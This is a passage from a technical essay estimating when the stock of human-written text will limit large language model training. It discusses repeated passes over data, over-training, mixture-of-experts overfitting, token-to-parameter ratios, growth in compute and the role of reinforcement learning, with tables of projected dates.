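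Kim and colleagues got a further gain from an ensemble, a set of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. They estimate that the best combination of large models, strong weight decay and ensembles would match the loss of the standard recipe trained on about five times as much text. That figure assumes unlimited compute, so a real training run would gain less. An ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for serving, though they kept 83 percent of its benefit by distilling eight models into one.

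### Over-trained models

An over-trained model is small relative to its text, which should protect it from overfitting. With r for the token ratio, as before, N/U equals (R + 1)/r, and the simple penalty of Lovelace and colleagues becomes

P × R × (R + 1)/r.

Four passes over the same text add about 0.014 to the loss of a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and 0.0007 at 400 tokens per parameter. A model trained on 400 tokens per parameter could make 16 passes before the added loss matched that of four passes at 20 tokens per parameter.

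The direct evidence is less favourable. Jha and colleagues compared models with 80 million active parameters, trained on either 20 or 80 tokens per active parameter, and found that a given number of passes did about the same damage at both ratios. Under the penalty above, the damage at the higher ratio should have been a quarter as large. They tested only one model size this way, while the law is based on many sizes and amounts of text, so some advantage for over-trained models still seems likely. Neither result suggests that over-training makes repetition more harmful.

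Repetition can therefore supply enough text for moderate over-training. In the earlier illustration with exponents of one third, a model half the compute-optimal size needed 2.5 times the text to reach the same loss. If the full-size model uses all the distinct text once, the half-size model can reach that loss in about 2.6 passes, taking R* as 7.8. A quarter-size model needs 14 times the text, which no number of passes can provide at that R*. Even at an R* of 14, it would take around 40 passes. These R* estimates are averages over models of different sizes, and a very small model should do somewhat better. But heavy over-training seems to require new text when the full-size model would already use the whole stock once.

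### Mixture-of-experts models

Jha and colleagues ran the most direct test of repetition and sparsity. They trained models with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters, and up to 8.5 billion total parameters. Every model of a given size processed the same number of tokens, but some runs used all new text and others repeated a smaller set. Among the smallest models, repetition began to hurt the performance of dense models at 8 passes over the text and of mixture-of-experts models at 4.

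In one comparison at that size, the MoE model had 64 experts, four of them active. With new text, its loss averaged 4.46 over 11 sets of held-out text, and the dense model's averaged 4.81. With 32 passes over a thirty-second of the text, the losses were 6.32 and 5.48. Repetition therefore raised the MoE model's loss by 2.8 times as much as the dense model's. The MoE model had 3 times as many total parameters, and the penalty of Lovelace and colleagues would give a ratio close to 2.8 if N meant total parameters. Other comparisons gave similar results. For example, repetition affected a dense model with 200 million parameters about as strongly as MoE models with 80 million active parameters and a similar total.

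If the damage from repetition depends on total parameters, the relevant ratio is tokens per total parameter. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 400 tokens per active parameter but only 22 per total parameter, so it should tolerate repetition about as well as a dense model trained at the dense rule. A compute-optimal model of the same sparsity would have only 6 or 7 tokens per total parameter, and the same number of passes should do about three times as much damage. Over-training therefore probably offsets much of the extra sensitivity of current sparse models. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the small dense models used to fit the law, and the comparison of 20 and 80 tokens per active parameter is evidence against it.

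Jha and colleagues suspect that the damage occurs because the experts become too specialized. They found that most of the router's choices became fixed early in training, so each expert kept receiving nearly the same tokens on every pass. This fixed routing may contribute to the damage, but it is unlikely to be the main cause, because dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, greatly reduced overfitting without making the routing more flexible.

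Dropout and related methods let MoE models stay ahead of dense ones even beyond 64 passes over the same text, though no method fully matched new text. Weight decay made little difference, but Jha and colleagues tried settings only up to 0.4, well below the 1 to 3.2 that helped in the dense experiments. Their models also had high losses for the amount of text used, which suggests the training was poorly tuned. The finding that sparse models overfit more is convincing, but better settings could move the threshold of 4 passes.

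*Can Mixture-of-Experts Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resources?* (Li, Lo and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company StepFun, used repeated text to compare MoE and dense models more fairly. With 2 billion total parameters and equal training compute, the best MoE design used about 20 percent of its parameters on each token and processed 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense model. To remove the advantage of extra text, Li and colleagues trained models with 7 billion total parameters on the same 68 billion distinct tokens. The MoE models made more passes over this text, probably between four and five for the best design. The repetition hurt them only slightly, and they still beat the dense model.

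*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2026), the revised version of the study, found that for the best 7-billion-parameter design, two passes over half the text did not beat one pass over all of it. More than two passes consistently made models of this size worse. The first version had concluded that two passes improved MoE models and that further passes did little harm.

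Repetition also affected some abilities more than others. After fine-tuning, the best MoE model scored 32.9 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, if it had trained on new text, and 24.6 percent if it had trained on repeated text. Guessing would give about 25 percent. Li and colleagues report that reasoning held up or improved, but this depends heavily on one test, where the score rose from 35.6 to 48.9. Scores on the two other reasoning tests in their detailed results fell. A small average loss can hide a large loss of factual knowledge, which makes sense if some facts appear only in the omitted text.

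Wu and colleagues found that sparsity made repetition less harmful, with R* rising from 4.4 to 6.9 at 50 percent sparsity, but their models were not mixtures of experts. Most of the parameters in their models are zero, and training regularly removes the smallest remaining ones and adds new ones at random. An MoE model with the same number of active parameters has more room to memorize, because it also stores many parameters that are idle for any given token. The result therefore probably doesn't carry over to MoE models.

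Developers rarely repeat all parts of a dataset equally. They may make many passes over an encyclopedia but only one over general web text. Jha and colleagues found that mixing in new web text reduced the damage from repeating academic papers, but not from repeating code. Developers can also relax the quality filter to repeat text less. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, one pass over unfiltered web text beat 32 passes over text filtered to less than a fortieth of its original size, and they expect a filter between these extremes to do better than either. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding computer code could double the effective amount of training text, even for models tested only on natural language.

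### Why scarce text lowers the best token ratio

A developer who has used all the distinct text once can put more compute into further passes or a larger model. Each further pass adds less than the one before. After four passes with an R* of 7.8, processing 1 percent more tokens raises the effective amount of text by only about 0.8 percent. Adding 1 percent more parameters still reduces the parameter penalty as much as before. The best split therefore moves towards more active parameters, and the token ratio falls.

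The calculations in the table use exponents of one third. Compute is relative to the budget at which a compute-optimal model uses all the distinct text once. The last two columns start from 20 tokens per parameter for a dense model and 100 per active parameter for a sparse one.

| Compute | Best number of passes | Dense token ratio | Sparse token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 5× | 2 | 15 | 77 |
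| 30× | 4 | 11 | 54 |
| 230× | 8 | 6 | 28 |

A run with 230 times the compute would use 15 times as many tokens if new text were unlimited, but with a fixed stock, the best run makes only 8 passes over it. The sparse column uses the same R* as the dense one, so it probably understates how fast the ratio falls for MoE models.

Muennighoff and colleagues advised the opposite, that a developer short of text should choose a smaller model and make more passes than the Chinchilla formula suggests. They tested this with 25 billion distinct tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. A model with 6.3 billion parameters and 9.7 passes reached a loss of 2.359, while one with 8.7 billion parameters and 7.1 passes reached 2.376.

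Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the formula's basic constants. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken these from Hoffmann's experiments, but the constants fit their own single-pass runs poorly. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted them, the same formula gave larger models and fewer passes as the best choice. The refitted constants also help explain the 25-billion-token test. By those constants, the best model with unlimited text would have had about 5.5 billion parameters and 51 tokens per parameter. The winning model had 38 tokens per parameter, a shift towards more parameters.

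Overfitting strengthens the shift towards larger models trained for fewer passes. At fixed compute, halving the number of passes allows a model twice as large. In the most detailed law of Lovelace and colleagues, the overfitting penalty grows roughly as the number of repeats to the power 1.7, but only as model size to the power 1.3, so the larger model with fewer passes overfits less. They tested the laws' recommendations by training the model that each one recommended for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

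| Law | Parameters | Passes | Tokens per parameter | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, repeats counted as new | 0.7 billion | 10 | 7 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.95 billion | 7 | 3.7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 0.7 | 17.7 |

Stronger weight decay partly reverses the shift because it makes further passes useful again. With 500 million tokens and 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the recommendation was 5 billion parameters and 2 passes at the usual weight decay, and 2.5 billion parameters and 4 passes at the stronger one. The second model was better, with a perplexity of 16.6 against 18.2.

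Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, showed how much fixed settings can distort these laws. For 100 million distinct tokens, the law of Lovelace and colleagues predicts that the best achievable loss starts to rise once compute passes about 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. When Baron and colleagues raised weight decay with model size and the number of passes, and added ensembles, loss kept falling up to 10²⁰ FLOP, the most compute they tried. In their recipe, model size and the number of passes eventually level off, and most further compute goes to more ensemble members. By their rule, a second member becomes worthwhile at about 10³⁰ FLOP for 50 trillion tokens, so ensembles are unlikely to matter soon for a developer with that much text.

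None of these laws can yet predict what repetition would do in the largest training runs. An example is a dense model with a trillion parameters that makes four passes over 50 trillion tokens. With the constants for the usual weight decay, the law of Lovelace and colleagues gives an overfitting penalty of 0.056, while the three extra passes lower the loss by only 0.003. With the constants for strong weight decay, the penalty is 0.00002 and the extra passes lower the loss by 0.0008. The two sets of constants therefore give opposite answers about whether four passes would help. Both sets come from models with at most a billion parameters and 6 billion distinct tokens. In the larger experiments of Muennighoff and colleagues, four passes were nearly harmless, which makes the second answer more plausible for a developer who tunes weight decay.

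Repetition should also lower the best sparsity, since idle experts add to overfitting, but the shift seems small over the first few passes. In the StepFun experiments, the best active share stayed at about 20 percent whether the text was new or repeated. In the tests by Jha and colleagues, dense models overtook sparse ones only after many more passes than a developer is likely to make. A developer making two to four passes therefore has little reason to give up a sparse design, though the most extreme sparsity becomes riskier. Finding the best sparsity for a given number of passes would take experiments that hold the distinct text and compute fixed while varying both active and total parameters, and nobody seems to have published any.

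## How much earlier text becomes the limit

A higher token ratio brings the limit forward by one to three years, depending on the ratio and how fast compute grows. A ratio five times the dense rule, which is about right for a compute-optimal sparse model, brings it forward by about a year. DeepSeek-V3's ratio, twenty times the dense rule, brings it forward by about two. In a projection from the largest training runs of 2026, a developer who kept to the dense rule would need the whole effective stock of 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2028, while one who trained on 100 to 400 tokens per active parameter would need it between late 2026 and late 2027. Slower growth in compute would push these dates back, and so probably would using a large share of compute for reinforcement learning.

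### The shift in years

Let x be the token ratio as a multiple of the dense rule, so that r = 20x. It covers sparsity and over-training together. A run needs a stock of S tokens when its compute reaches 6S²/r, so raising the ratio x-fold divides that compute by x. If the largest training runs grow g-fold a year, they take ln x / ln g years to grow by a factor of x. The limit therefore arrives earlier by

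ln x / ln g years.

| Token ratio relative to the dense rule | Compute grows 4-fold a year | Compute grows 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 1.2 years earlier | 1.0 years earlier |
| 10× | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 20× | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 100× | 3.3 | 2.9 |

The growth rates come from Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which recommends 4- to 5-fold a year to summarize the recent trend and as a baseline for forecasts. For the largest language models alone, Epoch AI estimates about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval from 4 to 6.

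The formula does not depend on the size of the stock of text. If Epoch AI's estimate is three times too high, text becomes the limit earlier, but the gap between the dates for the dense rule and a higher ratio stays the same. This is exact only for a fixed stock. If the stock grows by 5 percent a year, the gaps in the table widen by less than a tenth.

Because the formula uses a logarithm, each doubling of the ratio, such as from 200 to 400 tokens per active parameter, brings the limit forward by only five or six months. The wide disagreement among scaling laws about the best ratio for sparse models therefore matters less for the date than for the compute.

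### The compute at the limit

GPT-6 Astra, one of the largest known training runs of 2026, used nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026). That is about twice the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI had listed as the largest known run.

Astra's figure is an outside estimate, but it fits what OpenAI has disclosed. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company called Astra its largest training run so far and said it used more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas. To reach the estimate in 100 days, 100,000 chips would each have had to average about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is plausible for current hardware.

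The table starts from 10²⁷ FLOP in September 2026, when OpenAI announced Astra, and assumes that a developer spends all its training compute on human text.

| Token ratio | Compute at which a run needs 300 trillion tokens | Multiple of Astra's compute | Date at 5-fold growth | Date at 4-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 27 | autumn 2028 | early 2029 |
| 100 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5.4 | autumn 2027 | late 2027 |
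| 400 | 1.35 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.35 | late 2026 | late 2026 |

A compute-optimal sparse model that reaches the limit in the middle row would be about as good as the dense model in the top row. Some of the further step to 400 comes from over-training, which lowers quality.

The bottom row is so close to the present that developers may already have reached it, depending on Astra's compute, which is uncertain. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that one 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At that compute and 400 tokens per active parameter, the run would need 294 trillion tokens, nearly the entire stock.

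By 2030, the ratio of tokens to parameters hardly affects whether developers reach the limit. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* finds that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will likely be feasible by the end of the decade, after allowing for planned growth in chip production and electricity supply. A later Epoch AI report, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, still projects that scaling will continue until then. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens under the dense rule, 1,800 trillion at 100 tokens per parameter and 3,700 trillion at 400. Even the lowest of these is 2.7 times the central estimate of the stock of text. To reach that scale by the end of 2030, training compute would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year from Astra, somewhat slower than the past trend.

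Rearranging the same formula gives the ratio at which compute and text run out together, r = 6S²/C. With Astra's compute and 300 trillion tokens, this is 540 tokens per active parameter. A developer who wants a higher ratio runs out of text before compute. Villalobos and colleagues made a similar comparison for their profit model in 2024, with budgets of 10²⁷ FLOP and 100 trillion tokens. Those budgets run out together at only 60 tokens per parameter, so a developer near the dense rule runs out of compute first, while one who over-trains by a factor of 5 runs out of text first.

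### The scenarios of Villalobos and colleagues

In their main forecast, Villalobos and colleagues put the limit in 2028, at about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If developers over-train their largest models by a factor of 5 from 2025 onwards, they reach the limit a year earlier, at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If they over-train by a factor of 100, the stock is fully in use by 2025.

The one-year shift agrees with the formula, but the two compute figures don't quite match. For a fixed stock, raising the ratio fivefold should cut the compute fivefold, from 5 × 10²⁸ to 10²⁸ FLOP, but it falls more than eightfold. Working backwards gives a stock of about 410 trillion tokens from the headline figure and about 320 trillion from the over-training figure. A year's growth in the web adds at most 10 percent to the stock, which is about a third of the difference, and rounding is too small to explain the rest. The most likely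 reason is that the two figures come from different projections of demand.

The headline date gives equal weight to projected compute and past growth in dataset sizes, while the over-training scenario uses only the compute projection. Past datasets already reflect over-training, since the largest ones known to Villalobos and colleagues were those of DBRX and Llama 3, which both had more than ten times the tokens per parameter that the dense rule gives. Starting from 2028 and subtracting the full shift for a higher ratio therefore counts some of the over-training twice.

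Comparing scenarios that all use the compute projection avoids this. Villalobos and colleagues' chart of three profit-maximizing policies shows developers using the whole stock between 2025 and 2030. The latest date must belong to the policy closest to the dense rule, so the unadjusted forecast based on compute alone is nearer 2030 than 2028. The gap between that policy and fivefold over-training is about three years, which is longer than the formula gives at 4- or 5-fold growth. Using whole-year dates explains some of the difference. Compute also grows more slowly in the later years of their projection, which lengthens the gaps.

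Going by disclosed data, the 2025 scenario did not come true. The largest dataset that a developer announced that year was Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens, or 13 percent of the effective stock of 300 trillion. The scenario has two conditions. A model must be over-trained by a factor of 100, which means 2,000 tokens per parameter, and its training run must reach 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which that ratio requires 300 trillion tokens. Scout met the first condition, with 2,353 tokens per active parameter, and Grok 4 met the second in 2025, but no model is known to have met both. Scout would have needed about 50 times as much compute to reach the limit at its own ratio.

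Grok 4 is the one case that leaves some doubt. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes it as pretrained on more data than any other model. With an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it could have processed 300 trillion tokens if it had fewer than about 280 billion active parameters, but there is no sign that its dataset was that large. Heavy over-training also makes the least sense for a model of that size.

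The other two scenarios are still possible. At 4- to 5-fold growth from Astra, the largest runs would reach 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the last quarter of 2027, matching the fivefold scenario. They would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the first half of 2029, up to a year later than the headline forecast.

The half of the forecast based on past growth gives an earlier date but has weaker support. If the largest dataset had kept growing 2.4-fold a year from Scout's 40 trillion tokens in April 2025, it would reach 300 trillion in the summer of 2027. However, none of the large open models of 2026 has been trained on more tokens than Scout.

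Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding parameters could sustain progress for three to six years after text becomes the limit. Progress would slow during that time and would take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. The slowdown would start sooner if text became the limit sooner.

### Which training run sets the date

Text becomes the limit when a single training run needs more tokens than exist. Total demand across the industry, or across one company's models, does not matter because training on a text does not use it up. If ten companies each train on the same 100 trillion tokens, each can train its next model on all of them again.

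That run does not have to be the one with the most compute, because training a small model on the whole stock takes far less, as the table shows.

| Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Compute for 300 trillion tokens | Share of Astra's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 37,500 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.4% |
| 49 billion (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 6,100 | 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9% |
| 104 billion (Kimi K3) | 2,900 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 19% |
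| 556 billion | 540 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 100% |
| 3 trillion | 100 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 540% |
| 15 trillion | 20 | 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2,700% |

Strictly speaking, text could have become the limit years ago for models as small as the one in the top row, but training them on that much text brings poor returns. With exponents of one third, going from 15 trillion tokens to 300 trillion lowers the reducible loss of an 8-billion-parameter model by about 11 percent. The same twentyfold increase in compute would lower the reducible loss of a compute-optimal model by 39 percent.

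Enough use could still justify it. The model's over-training factor would be about 1,900, which is worthwhile under the rule k = (1 + q)³ if serving costs about 11 times as much as training. If an operation costs the same in serving as in training, the model would have to serve some 10,000 trillion tokens. At the 125 billion tokens a day reported for OpenAI in 2024, that would take over 200 years. If serving operations cost 18 times as much, as in the pessimistic case of Sardana and colleagues, the figure drops to about 570 trillion tokens, or 12 years at the same rate. Use has grown a lot since 2024, so a small model in a very popular product might reach that total. But its developer could also distil it from a larger model, which takes less text.

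A shortage of text for small models would also matter less. It would prevent only slight improvements at a given size, and a developer who wanted a better model could build a larger one. The relevant date for a forecast of AI progress is when text limits the most capable models.

If all of Astra's training compute had gone into processing human text once, the model would need more than 556 billion active parameters to stay within the stock. That is over five times as many as Kimi K3, one of the largest open models. OpenAI may well have built a model that large. If Astra is smaller, much of its compute must have gone to something else, such as more passes over the text, synthetic text, images or reinforcement learning. Leading developers may therefore have begun to work around the limit without announcing that they had reached it.

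### A ratio that keeps rising

The formula compares two constant ratios. If the ratio itself grows by a factor of v each year, the compute needed to reach the limit falls by the same factor each year while available compute rises. The time left until the limit is then

ln(C*/C₀) / (ln g + ln v) years,

where C₀ is the compute of the largest run today and C* is the compute at the limit for today's ratio.

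Epoch AI's trend for open models would make v about 3.1, but the largest open models have stopped following it. The growth rates for datasets and compute that Space War reports imply a v of about 1.5. Increasing sparsity alone could produce a v nearly that high. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that leading models will go from one active parameter in 8 in 2026 to one in 30 in 2028. It estimates that the first level of sparsity cuts the compute needed to a third of a dense model's, and the second to a sixth. The best token ratio rises roughly in proportion to the compute saved, so it would double in those two years, which gives a v of 1.4.

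With compute growing 4-fold a year and v at 1.5, a developer who starts at 20 tokens per parameter reaches the limit in 1.8 years instead of 2.4. For a developer who starts at 100, the time falls from 1.2 years to 0.9. The effect is smaller for developers who start at high ratios, because the ratio has less time to rise. At a v of 3.1, a developer would reach the limit in about 1.3 years from a ratio of 20 and about 0.7 years from a ratio of 100.

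The ratio seems more likely to level off as the limit approaches, though, than to keep rising until text runs out. Developers who see a shortage coming have good reason to add active parameters instead of more text, and they give up little by doing so because the loss curve is fairly flat near its minimum. The constant-ratio dates are therefore a reasonable guide.

### Slower growth in compute

When compute grows more slowly, every date moves later and the gaps between them widen. A ratio five times the dense rule brings the limit forward by 1.5 years at 3-fold growth and by 1.8 years at 2.5-fold growth. From Astra's level, a run at 20 tokens per parameter would need the whole stock in the autumn of 2029 at 3-fold growth and in the spring of 2030 at 2.5-fold. At 100 tokens per parameter, the dates are the spring and summer of 2028. For a developer already at 400 tokens per parameter, the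 growth rate makes little difference, because the limit is at most a few months away at either rate.

Growth in training compute may already have slowed. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, puts GPT-4's training at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, three and a half years before Astra, so the compute of its largest disclosed models grew about 3-fold a year. Astra also used only about twice as much compute as Grok 4, released in July 2025. If the largest runs kept growing at that pace, a dense-rule run would not need the full stock until 2032, and a run at 100 tokens per parameter would not need it until 2029. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, and Mythos 5 may have used somewhat more compute than Astra. Still, 5-fold growth now looks like the optimistic end of the range for compute.

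Part of the past growth in training compute came from longer training runs, which can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that the time spent training leading models has increased 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Once a run would take more than about nine months, a developer does better to start later with newer chips and methods. On the current trend, runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stop getting longer, 5-fold annual growth in compute would slow to about 3.6-fold, and 4-fold growth to about 2.9-fold, unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

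More chips may also be harder to get. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Epoch AI estimates that chips of a given speed also get cheaper by about 1.35-fold a year, so the two companies' spending buys between 4 and 5.4 times as much compute each year. That is enough to fund past rates of growth for now.

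But the leading companies' compute can grow faster than chip production only if they take a larger share of the chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their combined compute grew 4-fold a year and the world's total grew 2.6-fold, they would use all of it by around the end of 2028. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects the companies' growth to slow as they approach that point, because their growth will depend more directly on how many chips the world makes.

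Slower growth affects the dense forecast most, because chip production can slow the leading companies down before a text limit in late 2028 or 2029, but mostly not before one in 2027. The true gap between the dense rule and higher ratios is therefore probably somewhat longer than the first table suggests.

### Reinforcement learning

All the dates so far are based on the assumption that developers spend their training compute on human text. But they spend a growing share of it on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The model writes most of the text itself, so this stage needs problems and ways to check answers, but few human-written documents.

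If a share f of training compute goes to reinforcement learning, only 1 − f is left for pretraining. The number of pretraining tokens falls by the square root of 1 − f, and the total compute at the limit rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Compared with a developer who spends everything on pretraining at the dense rule, the limit then arrives earlier by

ln(x(1 − f)) / ln g years.

The table shows the result for 5-fold growth in compute.

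| Share spent on reinforcement learning | Ratio 5× the dense rule | 20× | 100× |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 years earlier | 1.9 earlier | 2.9 earlier |
| 50% | 0.6 earlier | 1.4 earlier | 2.4 earlier |
| 80% | no change | 0.9 earlier | 1.9 earlier |
| 90% | 0.4 later | 0.4 earlier | 1.4 earlier |

Splitting compute evenly between pretraining and reinforcement learning delays the limit by only five months. Reinforcement learning would have to use 80 percent of the compute to offset a tokens-per-parameter ratio five times the dense-model rule, and 95 percent to offset a ratio twenty times the rule.

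Nobody outside the leading companies knows the current share. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* shows that the balance between stages can shift quickly. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the model before it, apparently because post-training was giving better returns but competition left no time to scale it up fully. Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI would return to larger runs once it had learned to scale post-training productively. OpenAI has since returned to larger runs with Astra, its largest. If Epoch AI's reasoning was also right, much of Astra's extra compute may have gone to reinforcement learning, in which case the estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP overstates its need for text.

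If pretraining's share of compute keeps falling, text becomes the limit even later. Suppose total compute grows 5-fold in a year while pretraining's share falls from 80 to 40 percent. Pretraining compute then grows only 2.5-fold, and the number of tokens a run needs grows by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.2.

Reinforcement learning could instead make the limit arrive earlier. The compute needed to generate attempts is proportional to the model's active parameters, so a developer who plans a lot of reinforcement learning has a reason to start from a smaller model, just as one who expects many users does. If reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pretraining, q in the over-training rule is 1 even before the model has any users, and the best over-training factor is 8. With half the compute left for pretraining and eight times as many tokens per parameter, the model needs twice as many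 tokens as before.

That result probably overstates the incentive. It assumes that a small model learns as much from each attempt as a large one with the same loss, and experiments with long reasoning suggest that very small models do not. Much of the compute for long attempts also goes to attention, which barely depends on the parameter count. The two effects could easily nearly cancel. If a developer keeps the ratio unchanged and uses half of its compute for reinforcement learning, it would reach the limit in spring 2027 at a ratio of 400 and in spring 2028 at a ratio of 100.

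### A larger or smaller stock

The compute at the limit depends on the square of the stock, so an error in the stock shifts the date twice as much as an error of the same factor in the ratio. A stock ten times as large delays the limit by about three years, and a ratio a hundred times as high brings it forward by the same amount. Over-training by a factor of 5 brings the limit forward as much as dividing the stock by 2.2. The table covers the 90 percent interval of Villalobos and colleagues.

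| Effective stock | Limit at 20 tokens per parameter | At 100 | At 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 6.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 300 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.35 × 10²⁷ |
| 1,000 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁹ | 6.0 × 10²⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁸ |

Astra's compute exceeds two of the nine values, both for the smallest stock. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI thinks feasible by 2030 exceeds eight of them. Text will limit the largest runs this decade unless developers have a stock near the top of the range and use a ratio near the dense rule, or compute grows much more slowly than Epoch AI expects. The first condition is unlikely to be met, since few large models released since 2024 have been anywhere near the dense rule.

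For sparse models, the lower half of the range seems more likely. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens counts about three passes over some 100 trillion distinct ones, but that allowance is based on dense models, and repetition harms mixture-of-experts models more. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* also seems to assume a smaller supply. It expects a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 to need 4.5 times as much data as it will have. At six times the dense ratio, that run would need about 630 trillion tokens if the best dense ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, and 890 trillion if it is 40. The supply would then be between 140 and 200 trillion tokens, which would bring the limit forward by another six months to a year.

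If the number of distinct tokens is close to 100 trillion, the top row of the table also marks the point where developers have to start repeating text. At 100 tokens per active parameter, a run with Astra's compute would need about 129 trillion tokens, so it would process some of the text twice. At 400 tokens per active parameter, it would make more than two and a half passes. Compute has to grow ninefold to get from the first repeated token to the full 300 trillion, which takes 1.4 to 1.6 years at the past rate. The shortage will therefore affect developers gradually, as each additional pass improves their models a little less than new text would have.
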